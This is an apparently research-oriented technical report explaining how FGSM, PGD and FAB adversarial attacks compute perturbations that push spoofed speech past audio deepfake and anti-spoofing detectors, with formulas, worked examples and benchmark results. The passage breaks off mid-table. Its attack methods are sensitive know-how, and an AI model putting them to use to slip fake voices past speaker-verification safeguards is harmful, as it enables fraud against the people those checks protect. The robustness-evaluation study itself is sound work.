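# FGSM, PGD and FAB attacks on spoofed speech detectors

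## What is a spoofed speech detector, and what does it mean to attack one?

A spoofed speech detector is a classifier that labels a voice recording either bona fide (spoken by a live human) or spoofed (synthesised from text, converted from another person's voice or replayed from an earlier recording). Engineers first built such detectors to protect automatic speaker verification, which a bank or a phone uses to check a person's identity by voice, so much of the literature calls them countermeasures or anti-spoofing systems. Other researchers, who have wider uses in mind such as forensics and combating telephone fraud and social media disinformation, call them audio deepfake detectors. The terms mean nearly the same thing, but Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) point out in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* that a replayed recording of the real speaker counts as a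 spoof but not as a deepfake.

Almost all current detectors are neural networks. Someone who can compute how a network's output responds to each input value can often find a tiny change to the input that flips the output. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) are procedures for finding such a change. Researchers devised them for image classifiers, but they can also make a speech detector pass a fake it would have caught, while the recording sounds much the same to a listener.

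### From waveform to decision

A digital voice recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the amplitude of the sound at one instant on a scale from −1 to 1. Kawa and colleagues prepare their recordings in a way that is common in the field. They resample to 16,000 samples per second, cut out silences longer than 0.2 seconds, and trim or repeat what remains until it lasts about 4 seconds, so each recording ends up with roughly 64,000 samples.

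The front end turns these numbers into features. A popular choice is linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC). The software slides a short window along the recording, measures the energy in equally wide frequency bands within each window, takes logarithms, and condenses the result with a cosine transform. With the settings of Kawa and colleagues (a 25-millisecond window, steps of 10 milliseconds, 80 coefficients), four seconds of speech become a grid of about 400 by 80 values, which a network can process much as it would a small greyscale image. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of the power spectrum without the cosine transform, which gives 863 frequency values in each of 600 windows. Other detectors have no hand-designed features. They take the waveform directly, and the first layers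 of the network extract the features.

The network then reduces the features to one number, the score. By convention, a higher score means that the recording is more likely to be bona fide. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026), the score s(v) is the network's raw output for the bona fide class on waveform v. The detector classifies v as bona fide if s(v) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and as spoofed otherwise. Liu and colleagues use the same rule, but their score is the cosine similarity between the network's internal representation of the recording and the weight vector for the bona fide class.

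Somebody has to choose the threshold τ, and a good network with a badly placed threshold is useless. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ASVspoof 5* from the 2024 round of the field's main public competition. Among the entries allowed to train on outside data, the one that best separated real from fake speech produced scores between 0 and 1. The organisers had preset the threshold for a different scale, at about −0.64, so the system would have accepted every recording. A simple rescaling of the scores largely fixed the problem. An attack succeeds only if it moves the score past τ, so a perturbation that works against one threshold can fail against a stricter one.

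### The detectors that recur

LCNN, the light convolutional neural network, processes a grid of spectral features as an image network would process an image. Its distinctive part is an activation called max-feature-map, which halves the number of a layer's output maps by splitting them into two groups and keeping the larger value at each position. Kawa and colleagues train an LCNN with 467,425 parameters on LFCC features. Liu and colleagues train two on log spectra, one with 10 million parameters and one with 0.51 million, along with SENet12, a small residual network about the same size as the smaller LCNN.

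SpecRNet also works on LFCC features and is designed to need little computation. The version that Kawa and colleagues test has 277,963 parameters, and LCNN needs 52% more processing time than it does.

RawNet3 takes the raw waveform as input. It comes from speaker recognition, where it succeeded RawNet2, and Kawa and colleagues believe they were the first to adapt it to detecting fakes. With 15.5 million parameters, it is by far the largest of the three detectors they tested. All three perform about equally well on clean recordings, with error rates between 1.8% and 2.6%, so any differences under attack do not come from one of them being a poor detector in general.

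AASIST, which Jung and colleagues introduced in *AASIST* (2021), is another raw-waveform detector and is now a standard point of comparison. According to *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024), an encoder modelled on RawNet2 first extracts features that vary over time and frequency. The network then arranges these features into two graphs, one for frequency and one for time, combines them using attention (learned weights on the links between nodes), and outputs a value for each class. Good detectors of this kind can be small; the light version of AASIST has 85,000 parameters.

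The newest family of detectors replaces the front end with a large speech model that someone else has already trained, and the usual example is wav2vec 2.0. A smaller classifier, often AASIST, classifies its output, and developers usually train the two together on labelled real and fake speech. Singh, Nair and colleagues, who work for a vendor of detectors, report in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) that the multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R, was trained on 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech. They credit Tak and colleagues with an early success for this pairing in 2022, an error rate of 0.82% on a standard test set. In the 2024 competition, front ends of this type dominated the top entries wherever the rules allowed them.

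### The ASVspoof recordings

Most of the evidence on attacks is based on recordings from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that grew out of a conference session in 2013. Each edition releases bona fide and spoofed speech, split into training, development and evaluation sets.

| Edition | Spoofed speech | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Speech synthesis and voice conversion, ten methods | about 100 |
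| 2017 | Replayed recordings | 42 |
| 2019, logical access | Synthesis and conversion, including neural methods | about 100 |
| 2019, physical access | Replay under simulated, controlled conditions | 106 |
| 2021, logical access and deepfake | Synthesis and conversion, with transmission and compression effects | about 100, plus 26 in the deepfake part |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 32 attack algorithms, old and new, some of them adversarial | about 2,000 |

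The speaker numbers come from *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), which documents the latest database. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the first two editions, and *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the third. The 2019 logical access set matters most here. Liu and colleagues attack detectors on it, and Kayhan and Yan do the same seven years later. Kayhan and Yan count 25,380 utterances for training, 24,844 for development and 71,237 for evaluation. Kawa and colleagues instead combine the 2021 deepfake set with two other collections, FakeAVCeleb and WaveFake, because detectors trained on a single collection tend to fail on fakes from elsewhere.

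When the organisers of ASVspoof 5 tested four of the top five systems from the open condition, which allowed outside training data, on older editions, error rates rose from 3% to 4% to between 10% and 27% without any adversarial attack. The recordings may be part of the cause. Bona fide speech in the 2015, 2019 logical access and 2021 sets comes mostly from one studio-quality source, and several editions contain accidental cues that help a detector separate bona fide from spoofed speech but are unrelated to synthesis. ASVspoof 5 uses speech from audiobook volunteers who recorded at home, and its designers evened out cues such as the length of silence at the start and end of a file. An error rate under attack therefore means little without the same detector's clean error rate on the same data.

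ASVspoof 5 was also the first edition to include adversarial attacks, which appear in seven of the 16 attack conditions in its evaluation set. The organisers used Malafide, which passes spoofed speech through a filter designed to mislead detectors, and Malacopula, which targets the speaker verification system. None of the seven conditions uses FGSM, PGD or FAB.

### Adversarial examples and their size

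An adversarial example is an input x plus a small perturbation δ, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong even though it looks or sounds like x to a person. In speech, the input can be the waveform, as in Kawa and colleagues' tests, or the spectrum, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) separates perturbations that make a verification system mistake one speaker for another from perturbations that get fake speech past the detector in front of that system. This report covers the second kind.

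"Small" needs a measure, and the literature on these attacks mostly uses two. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which makes it the square root of the perturbation's energy:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A click that changes one sample by 0.1 and a faint hiss that changes 10,000 samples by 0.001 each have the same L2 norm, since √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1, but the click's L-infinity norm is a hundred times larger. An L-infinity limit of 0.001 would rule out the click but allow the hiss throughout the recording, whereas an L2 limit of 0.1 would allow either and let the attacker choose how to distribute the change across samples. The limit is called the budget, ε. FGSM and PGD keep the perturbation within a budget, while FAB has no budget and searches for the smallest perturbation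 that changes the decision.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target detector's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each input value. Kayhan and Yan justify this strong assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The assumption can also hold in practice, because trained copies of AASIST and several other detectors are free to download, and anyone who deploys one unchanged gives attackers white-box access.

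A transfer attack requires less access to the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own detector and tries the result on the target, hoping that both make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues call this a black-box attack and describe how an attacker could train the substitute detector on available data or on the target's outputs for queries. Kawa and colleagues use the term more carefully, specifying that the attacker lacks the target's weights but knows the datasets and common preprocessing steps. That is realistic for an academic detector, but a company that trains on private recordings reveals less, so results from this set-up probably overstate somewhat how well the attack would work against that company's detector.

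### What the attacker wants

Liu and colleagues set up their attack as a maximisation. With the detector's parameters θ held fixed, they look for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, as large as possible for the true label y:

max Loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Because y is the recording's true label, this pushes a spoofed recording towards "bona fide" and a bona fide one towards "spoofed", which makes the attack untargeted. Kawa and colleagues also alter their full test set, including the real speech.

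A forger has the narrower aim of making a fake pass as real. This is evasion, the threat that most people have in mind. Kayhan and Yan start from a spoofed recording that the detector catches, s(v) < τ, and look for a δ within the budget such that s(v + δ) ≥ τ. They leave bona fide speech unchanged. Someone might also want a genuine recording to look fake, to discredit a true statement or lock a customer out of an account, but it is hard to think of one person who needs both across an entire test set. Untargeted results are therefore best read as a measure of how fragile a detector is. They overstate what a forger gains, because half of the damage is to recordings that the forger has no reason to alter.

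### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the equal error rate (EER). When the threshold τ is very low, the detector accepts everything. As τ rises, the share of bona fide speech rejected can only grow and the share of spoofed speech accepted can only shrink. The EER is the value of the two shares when they are equal.

Suppose a test has ten bona fide and ten spoofed recordings, and at the threshold τ one bona fide recording scores too low and one spoofed recording scores too high. Both error rates are one in ten, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10%. An untargeted attack then moves eight of the nine correctly classified recordings in each class across τ, while the two existing errors remain errors. Nine of the ten bona fide recordings now score below τ and nine of the ten spoofed ones score above it. Both error rates are now nine in ten, so the EER is 90%.

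A detector that guessed at random would have an EER of about 50%. An EER above 50% means that the scores still separate the two classes, but in the wrong order. With an EER of 90%, anybody who swapped the detector's two labels would classify 18 of the 20 recordings correctly.

The attack success rate, unlike the EER, is measured at a fixed threshold. It is the share of attacked recordings, among those the detector classified correctly before the attack, that it misclassifies afterwards. For the spoofed recordings in the example, it is eight out of nine, or 89%. If the attacker had aimed only at evasion and left the bona fide recordings unaltered, that figure would stay the same, but the EER would change. At the old threshold, the detector would accept 90% of the spoofed speech and reject 10% of the bona fide speech, so an evaluator would have to raise τ to make the two rates equal. The detector's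 operator could have found that new threshold only by using the attacked recordings and their true labels.

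## How do FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation?

FGSM and PGD are two ways of solving the problem that Liu and colleagues set up, maximising the detector's loss within the budget. The loss stands in for the decision, which the attacker wants to change. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that no given increase in loss guarantees a misclassification. Attackers use the loss anyway because it varies smoothly with the input, whereas the decision stays constant until it flips and so has no useful gradient.

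FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one number per input value, and change the input to raise the loss. Training instead lowers the loss by changing the weights, using the gradient with respect to them. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can compute either gradient.

### FGSM: one step

The first attack on modern image networks used a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which was too slow to produce adversarial examples in bulk. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) started from a linear classifier and derived a method fast enough to use during training.

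A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes its score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, regardless of the others. The attacker therefore raises the score most by setting δᵢ to ε where the weight wᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative, which gives δ = ε·sign(w). The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if the n weights have average magnitude m.

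Because of the factor n, tiny changes can be enough. In a four-second recording of 64,000 samples, a change of 0.001 per sample can move a linear score by 64 times the average weight. If the weights are of similar size, random noise of the same amplitude would typically move the score by only about a quarter of the average weight, because the contributions mostly cancel. In a related test on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

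Neural networks are not linear, but over a small enough region a straight-line approximation of the loss is close:

Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ Loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓ Loss(θ, x, y)

The gradient g now plays the part of the weights, and the same argument gives the FGSM perturbation:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(θ, x, y))

This is the exact solution if the loss is linear everywhere within the budget. It is also exact for logistic regression, whose loss is curved but depends on the input only through a linear score. On a logistic regression that classified images of 3s and 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), a benchmark of recent detectors, applies the same formula to audio.

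Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success on deep networks as evidence that these networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing where a network changes from one linear piece to the next along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but FGSM can still work because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so the gradient at the original image can remain a useful guide for some distance.

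### A detector with two inputs

For example, a linear detector with weights (3, −4) gives a recording v the score s(v) = 3v₁ − 4v₂ and classifies it as bona fide if the score is above 0. A bona fide recording v = (0.6, 0.2) scores 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the detector classifies it correctly. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the loss gradient points in the direction (−3, 4).

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and adds (−ε, ε), which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The score drops from 1 to 0.3 at ε = 0.1, which leaves the decision unchanged, and to −0.4 at ε = 0.2, which flips it. The smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is 1/7.

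An L2 budget limits the perturbation's total energy, so the attacker gains most by making larger changes where the weights are large. The best direction is the gradient scaled to length 1, here (−0.6, 0.8). Each unit of L2 norm in this direction lowers the score by 5, the length of the weight vector, so the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is 1/5. PGDL2 with a budget of 0.25 lowers the score to 1 − 1.25 = −0.25.

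| Perturbation | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1: (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2: (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.200 | 0.283 | −0.4 |
| Smallest L-infinity change: (−1/7, 1/7) | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Smallest L2 change: (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0 |
| PGDL2, ε = 0.25: (−0.15, 0.20) | 0.200 | 0.250 | −0.25 |

A score of exactly 0 still counts as bona fide, so an attacker has to go slightly past these minimum values. A forger whose fake scored −1 would use the same perturbations with the signs reversed.

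### PGD: many small steps

On a curved loss, the gradient changes as the input moves. PGD deals with this by taking a short step, computing the gradient again at the new point and repeating. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its use as an attack to papers by Kurakin and colleagues and by Madry and colleagues in 2017 and 2018. It works as follows:

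1. Start from the original recording, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current point and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest one that does not. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, K.
5. Optionally, restart from a new random point and, after several runs, keep the result with the highest loss.

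For an L-infinity budget, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

The clip function treats each value separately. A value that has reached 1.3ε goes back to ε, and values inside the range stay as they are. For an L2 budget, the step follows the normalised gradient, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor if it is too large:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, then δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

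In the two-input example, three steps of size 0.1 produce (−0.18, 0.24), which has an L2 norm of 0.3. With a budget of 0.25, the projection multiplies both values by 0.25/0.3 to give (−0.15, 0.20), as in the table. Because this detector is linear, its gradient never changes, and PGD is no better than a single step of the right length. Attacks on real inputs must also clip every value to its valid range, such as −1 to 1 for a waveform.

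Dividing the gradient by ‖g‖₂ gives every step the same length. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* introduces the division because a step along the raw gradient can be too short to matter. The single-step version is called Fast Gradient L2, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) attributes to Kurakin and colleagues.

The names of the iterated attacks vary more between papers. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a Basic Iterative Method, also called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, which starts from the original input, steps by the sign of the gradient and clips the result. Liu and colleagues use the same update, add random restarts and call it PGD. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024) uses I-FGSM for the sign-based update and PGD for steps along the gradient itself, so the "PGD attacks" reported in two speech papers may be different algorithms.

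Restarts help because PGD can get stuck at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere within the budget. Each restart repeats all the steps, so PGD with ten steps and five restarts needs 50 gradient computations per recording, while FGSM needs one.

### Overshooting and the step size

FGSM always spends its whole budget in the direction that the gradient gives at the starting point, and on a curved loss it can go too far. Suppose that an attack changes a single input value by δ and that the score is then

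s(δ) = 1 − 40δ + 200δ²

with the threshold at 0 as before. At δ = 0 the score is 1 and falling, so FGSM increases δ. With ε = 0.1 it lands on a score of −1 and the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.2 it lands on 1 − 8 + 8 = 1, exactly where it started. The larger budget has not made the detector any safer, since it still allows δ = 0.1, but FGSM never tries that value.

PGD with a budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.04 approximately finds it. It moves to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, where the slope has reversed, and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12, with a score of −0.92 at both. With steps of 0.2, however, PGD would alternate between 0 and 0.2 and never flip the decision.

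FGSM did less damage to the speech detectors LCNN and SpecRNet when Kawa and colleagues raised its budget, whereas PGDL2 did more damage with every increase. They don't explain the pattern, but overshooting is a plausible cause, because PGDL2 took ten steps and could correct its direction between them.

The choice of step size α therefore matters. Liu and colleagues set it to the budget divided by the number of steps. This is cautious, because a value that starts at the original input reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction, and one that starts at −ε after a random restart can rise no higher than 0. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* states a step size of 20 for budgets of 0.06 and below. The 20 is probably the number of steps, since sign steps of that size would move every value with a non-zero gradient to one edge of the budget or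 the other at each iteration.

Croce and Hein consider the fixed step size one of PGD's main weaknesses. They found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running many steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. On 43 image classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32. On average, though, the classifiers kept 54.0% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step variant that was most often the strongest, so a sensible fixed step usually comes close.

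### When the gradient misleads

Both attacks depend on the gradient, and a detector with an uninformative gradient can look robust when it is not. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can arise by accident from the loss function alone. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. If a detector has one output z for the true label and another, z′, for the wrong one, the general formula in Croce and Hein reduces to

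∇ₓ Loss = (1 − p)(∇ₓz′ − ∇ₓz)

The second bracket points towards the decision boundary, and the first shrinks as the detector grows more confident. With p = 0.999999, the gradient is a million times smaller than the second bracket, so a step along the raw gradient barely changes the input. Sign steps and normalised steps avoid this problem because they discard the gradient's size, but they also fail once p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

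Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published image classifier. They ran 100 steps of L-infinity PGD on 1,000 test images and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little. They then divided the network's outputs by constants of up to 1,000, which lowered its confidence without changing its decisions, and PGD became far more effective. An attacker can also avoid the problem by maximising z′ − z, a loss due to Carlini and Wagner whose gradient has no factor of 1 − p. Croce and Hein's own replacement loss can't be used on a detector with only two outputs, because it divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs.

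A gradient can also be large and still point in the wrong direction. Wiyatno and colleagues describe image networks trained on FGSM examples, where the gradient near the original input points away from the directions in which the loss eventually rises highest. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by taking a small random step before the gradient step, while keeping the total perturbation within the budget. On one such network, this beat even two steps of iterative FGSM, which suggests that the gradient was misleading, since a random step should not otherwise be more useful than a computed one.

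Withstanding FGSM, or PGD at one setting, is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published image classifiers, nearly all presented as robust, with two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB and an attack that needs no gradients. Almost all did worse than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

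## How does FAB find the decision boundary?

FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging perturbation within a budget, whereas FAB looks for the smallest one that changes the decision. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) distinguish these two problems. They measure an attack with a budget by how often it succeeds at that budget, and an attack that minimises the perturbation by the average size of its perturbations.

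Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, state the second problem as

min ‖δ‖, subject to: the classifier gets x + δ wrong, and x + δ stays within the valid input range

Finding the exact smallest perturbation that flips the decision takes far too long for a large network, so FAB approximates it. The size of the perturbation FAB finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, because that perturbation does flip the decision but a smaller one may exist.

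### A flat approximation of the boundary

With z and z′ again as the detector's outputs for the true and the wrong label, the margin at a point u is

m(u) = z(u) − z′(u)

The margin is positive where the detector is right and negative where it is wrong, so the decision boundary is the set of points where it equals zero. In a neural network this boundary is curved and has no simple formula. FAB replaces it with a flat one, using the gradient w = ∇m(u) at the current point:

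m(u) + w·(p − u) = 0

The points p that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. The distance from u to the hyperplane is then easy to compute:

L-infinity distance = |m(u)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

L2 distance = |m(u)| / ‖w‖₂

For the linear detector with weights (3, −4) and a recording that scores 1, these formulas give minimum changes of 1/7 and 1/5. A classifier with more than two classes has one such hyperplane for each wrong class, and FAB uses the nearest one.

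FAB then projects u onto the hyperplane, moving it to the closest point there. In the L-infinity norm, ignoring the input range, this changes every value by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin. For a two-class detector, this is an FGSM step, except that FAB computes the step size from the margin and the gradient, while in FGSM the attacker chooses it.

The projection must keep every sample within the valid input range, so a sample already at 1 cannot go any higher. FAB compensates by moving the other samples further. The projection takes about as long as sorting the input values, which is quick compared with running a large network. If the hyperplane lies entirely outside the valid range, FAB moves to the corner of the range nearest to it.

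### The algorithm

FAB keeps track of the original input x and a current point u, which starts at x. One run goes as follows:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at u, which gives the hyperplane.
2. Project u onto the hyperplane, and project x onto the same hyperplane. Call the two changes δᵤ and δₓ.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, going past the hyperplane by a factor η, and clip the result to the valid range.
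4. If the classifier gets the new u wrong, store u if it is the closest such point to x so far. Then step back towards x.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a fixed number of times, usually 100 in Croce and Hein's experiments.
6. Search between x and the stored point for a closer one.

Step 3 uses the formulas

α = min(‖δᵤ‖ / (‖δᵤ‖ + ‖δₓ‖), α_max)

u ← clip((1 − α)(u + η·δᵤ) + α(x + η·δₓ))

If FAB projected only the current point u, it would reach the boundary, but often further from x than necessary. Projecting x as well keeps the result closer to x. The projection of x is less reliable, though, because FAB computed the hyperplane at u and x may be some distance away. Its weight α is therefore small when u is near the boundary, and never exceeds α_max, which Croce and Hein set to 0.1 or 0.05.

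The overshoot η is at least 1. When η is 1, the new point lies on the hyperplane but may not have crossed the real boundary, which is curved. Croce and Hein found that a slightly larger η helps the attack cross the boundary sooner.

The step back in step 4 is

u ← (1 − β)x + βu, with β = 0.9

This removes a tenth of the perturbation and restarts the search from a point that is usually still close to the boundary. As the cycle repeats, u follows the boundary while moving closer to x.

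The stored point is normally a little beyond the boundary, partly because of η. The final search assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the stored point x_out and the original x, and estimates where it reaches zero:

x* = x_out + (x − x_out) · |m(x_out)| / (|m(x_out)| + m(x))

The denominator in this formula is the sum of the two margins' sizes, but Croce and Hein print it as the difference. That is probably a misprint, since using the difference would miss the boundary even on a linear classifier. FAB checks the decision at x*, replaces the end of the line on the same side of the boundary with x*, and repeats. Three rounds are enough in all of Croce and Hein's experiments.

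An attacker can also restart FAB from random points. Each new run starts at a distance from x of half the norm of the best perturbation so far, or half a preset value if FAB has found none. Each FAB iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while PGD needs one of each, so Croce and Hein allowed PGD 150 iterations for every 100 of FAB.

### What FAB adds to DeepFool

The idea of projecting onto a flat approximation of the boundary comes from DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016. DeepFool projects the current point, then clips it to the valid range, and stops at the first misclassified point. It does not bias its steps towards the original input, step back, run a final search or restart. This makes it very fast, but it cannot shrink a perturbation once it has found one.

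Croce and Hein added their changes to DeepFool in stages and tested each version on an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Every addition made the attack stronger. With pixel values between 0 and 1, successful perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.508 for DeepFool and 0.326 for FAB. The difference was smaller on an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where the averages were 0.008 and 0.006.

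### Rescaling the outputs changes nothing

FAB avoids the gradient masking that can stall PGD on a very confident network. Multiplying both of a detector's outputs by 1,000 leaves its decisions unchanged but makes the margin and its gradient 1,000 times larger. The factor cancels in the distance formulas, so the hyperplane does not move. Adding a constant to both outputs also has no effect, because it cancels in the margin. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same adversarial example in both cases.

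Croce and Hein show how much this can matter with a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had presented as a defence. Under L-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255, the network still classified 90.2% of the test images correctly. Dividing its outputs by a million let PGD bring accuracy down to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB, which has no step size to choose, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling.

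Scaling the margin does not affect FAB, which is convenient for speech detectors that have a single output s. *audio deepfake adversarial attacks*, the code Kawa, Plata and Syga released with their paper, turns this output into the pair (−s, s), which doubles the margin.

FAB can fail when the gradient points in the wrong direction, despite its scale invariance. Croce and Hein also tested a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues that classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. FAB did not reduce this accuracy, but Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

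### How FAB compares with PGD on images

The experiments in the FAB paper cover nine image classifiers: an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones for each of three collections. For each network, Croce and Hein chose five limits on the perturbation's norm and measured robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each image within the limit. A lower value means a stronger attack. These are the averages:

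| Images and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 58.8 | 46.1 | 45.5 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 | 56.1 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet, L-infinity | 35.6 | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 33.2 |

PGD and FAB each had 100 restarts on the first two collections and ten on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Croce and Hein gave PGD an advantage by first searching for the step sizes that worked best on average.

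PGD and FAB were about equally strong in the L-infinity norm, which Kawa and colleagues use for FAB on speech. FAB's large lead in the L2 norm came mostly from the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, where PGD largely failed. Without that network, accuracy under L2 attack averaged 43.0% for PGD and 39.6% for FAB. FAB had its worst result on the same network under L-infinity attack, where it left 81.3% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.325, compared with 64.7% for PGD.

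FAB's clearer advantage is that one run is enough to test every perturbation limit. It records the smallest perturbation it finds for each image, so an evaluator can later count how many fall below any limit. PGD needs a new run for each limit. For five limits on the CIFAR-10 networks, PGD took 31,900 seconds and FAB took 12,093. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD would need less time if it skipped images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller limit.

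### What a large overshoot does

Croce and Hein set η to 1.05 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 1.3 for Restricted ImageNet. Kawa and colleagues set it to 10, 20 and 30 for speech. The effect of such large values is easy to calculate for a linear detector. The calculation below is original to this report.

Ignore clipping, and measure positions along the line from the original recording, at 0, to the nearest point on the boundary, at 1. A point at 2 then has a perturbation twice as large as necessary. For a linear detector the hyperplane is the boundary itself, and every FAB update stays on this line. From position t, the next position is

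1 + (η − 1)·[(1 − α)(1 − t) + α]

With α_max = 0.1 and β = 0.9, FAB produces these positions:

| | η = 1.05 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First point | 1.05 | 10 |
| After stepping back | 0.945 | 9 |
| Second point | 1.005 | −62.9 |
| Third point | 1.009 | 519.5 |

With η = 1.05, the first point is 5% beyond the boundary. FAB then steps back to the near side, and its next point is only about 0.5% beyond the boundary. FAB stores this point, which is the best of the three.

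With η = 10, the first point is ten times as far from the original as necessary. FAB then steps back to 9, which is still well past the boundary, so the next projection points back towards the original. FAB multiplies this step by ten as well and lands at −62.9, far on the other side, where the detector is correct again. The third point flips the decision but is much further from the original than the first. When α is at its limit of 0.1, each update multiplies the distance to the boundary by roughly 0.9(η − 1), which is 8.1 for η = 10, so the points keep moving further out and FAB never improves on its first point.

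On the detector with weights (3, −4), the smallest L-infinity change is 1/7. With η = 1.05, FAB's second point changes each value by about 0.144 and takes the score from 1 to just below 0. With η = 10, its first point changes each value by 1.43 and takes the score to −9. The final search would bring either point back to the boundary, because the search's first estimate is exact on a linear detector. Without the final search, a large η multiplies the smallest perturbation by ten for η = 10 and by thirty for η = 30.

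A real network can behave differently because its gradient varies with the input. The hyperplane that FAB computes at the overshot point may have a different slope and orientation, so a later point could turn out closer than the first. The first point might not flip the decision at all, just as FGSM can jump over the region where it would have succeeded. The boundary can also be further away than the gradient suggests, in which case a large overshoot may cross it in one update where η = 1.05 needs several. Clipping also limits how far any sample can move. The size of the perturbation therefore follows η more closely when the detector is more nearly linear over that distance.

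### The Torchattacks version

Researchers often run FAB from a software library, and the version there may not match the published algorithm. The speech attacks of Kawa and colleagues use a slightly modified copy of Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks on image classifiers. The original library code has the same defaults as the paper for the main parameters, with η = 1.05, α_max = 0.1 and β = 0.9, but it differs in several other ways:

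| | Croce and Hein's paper | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | usually 100 | 10 by default |
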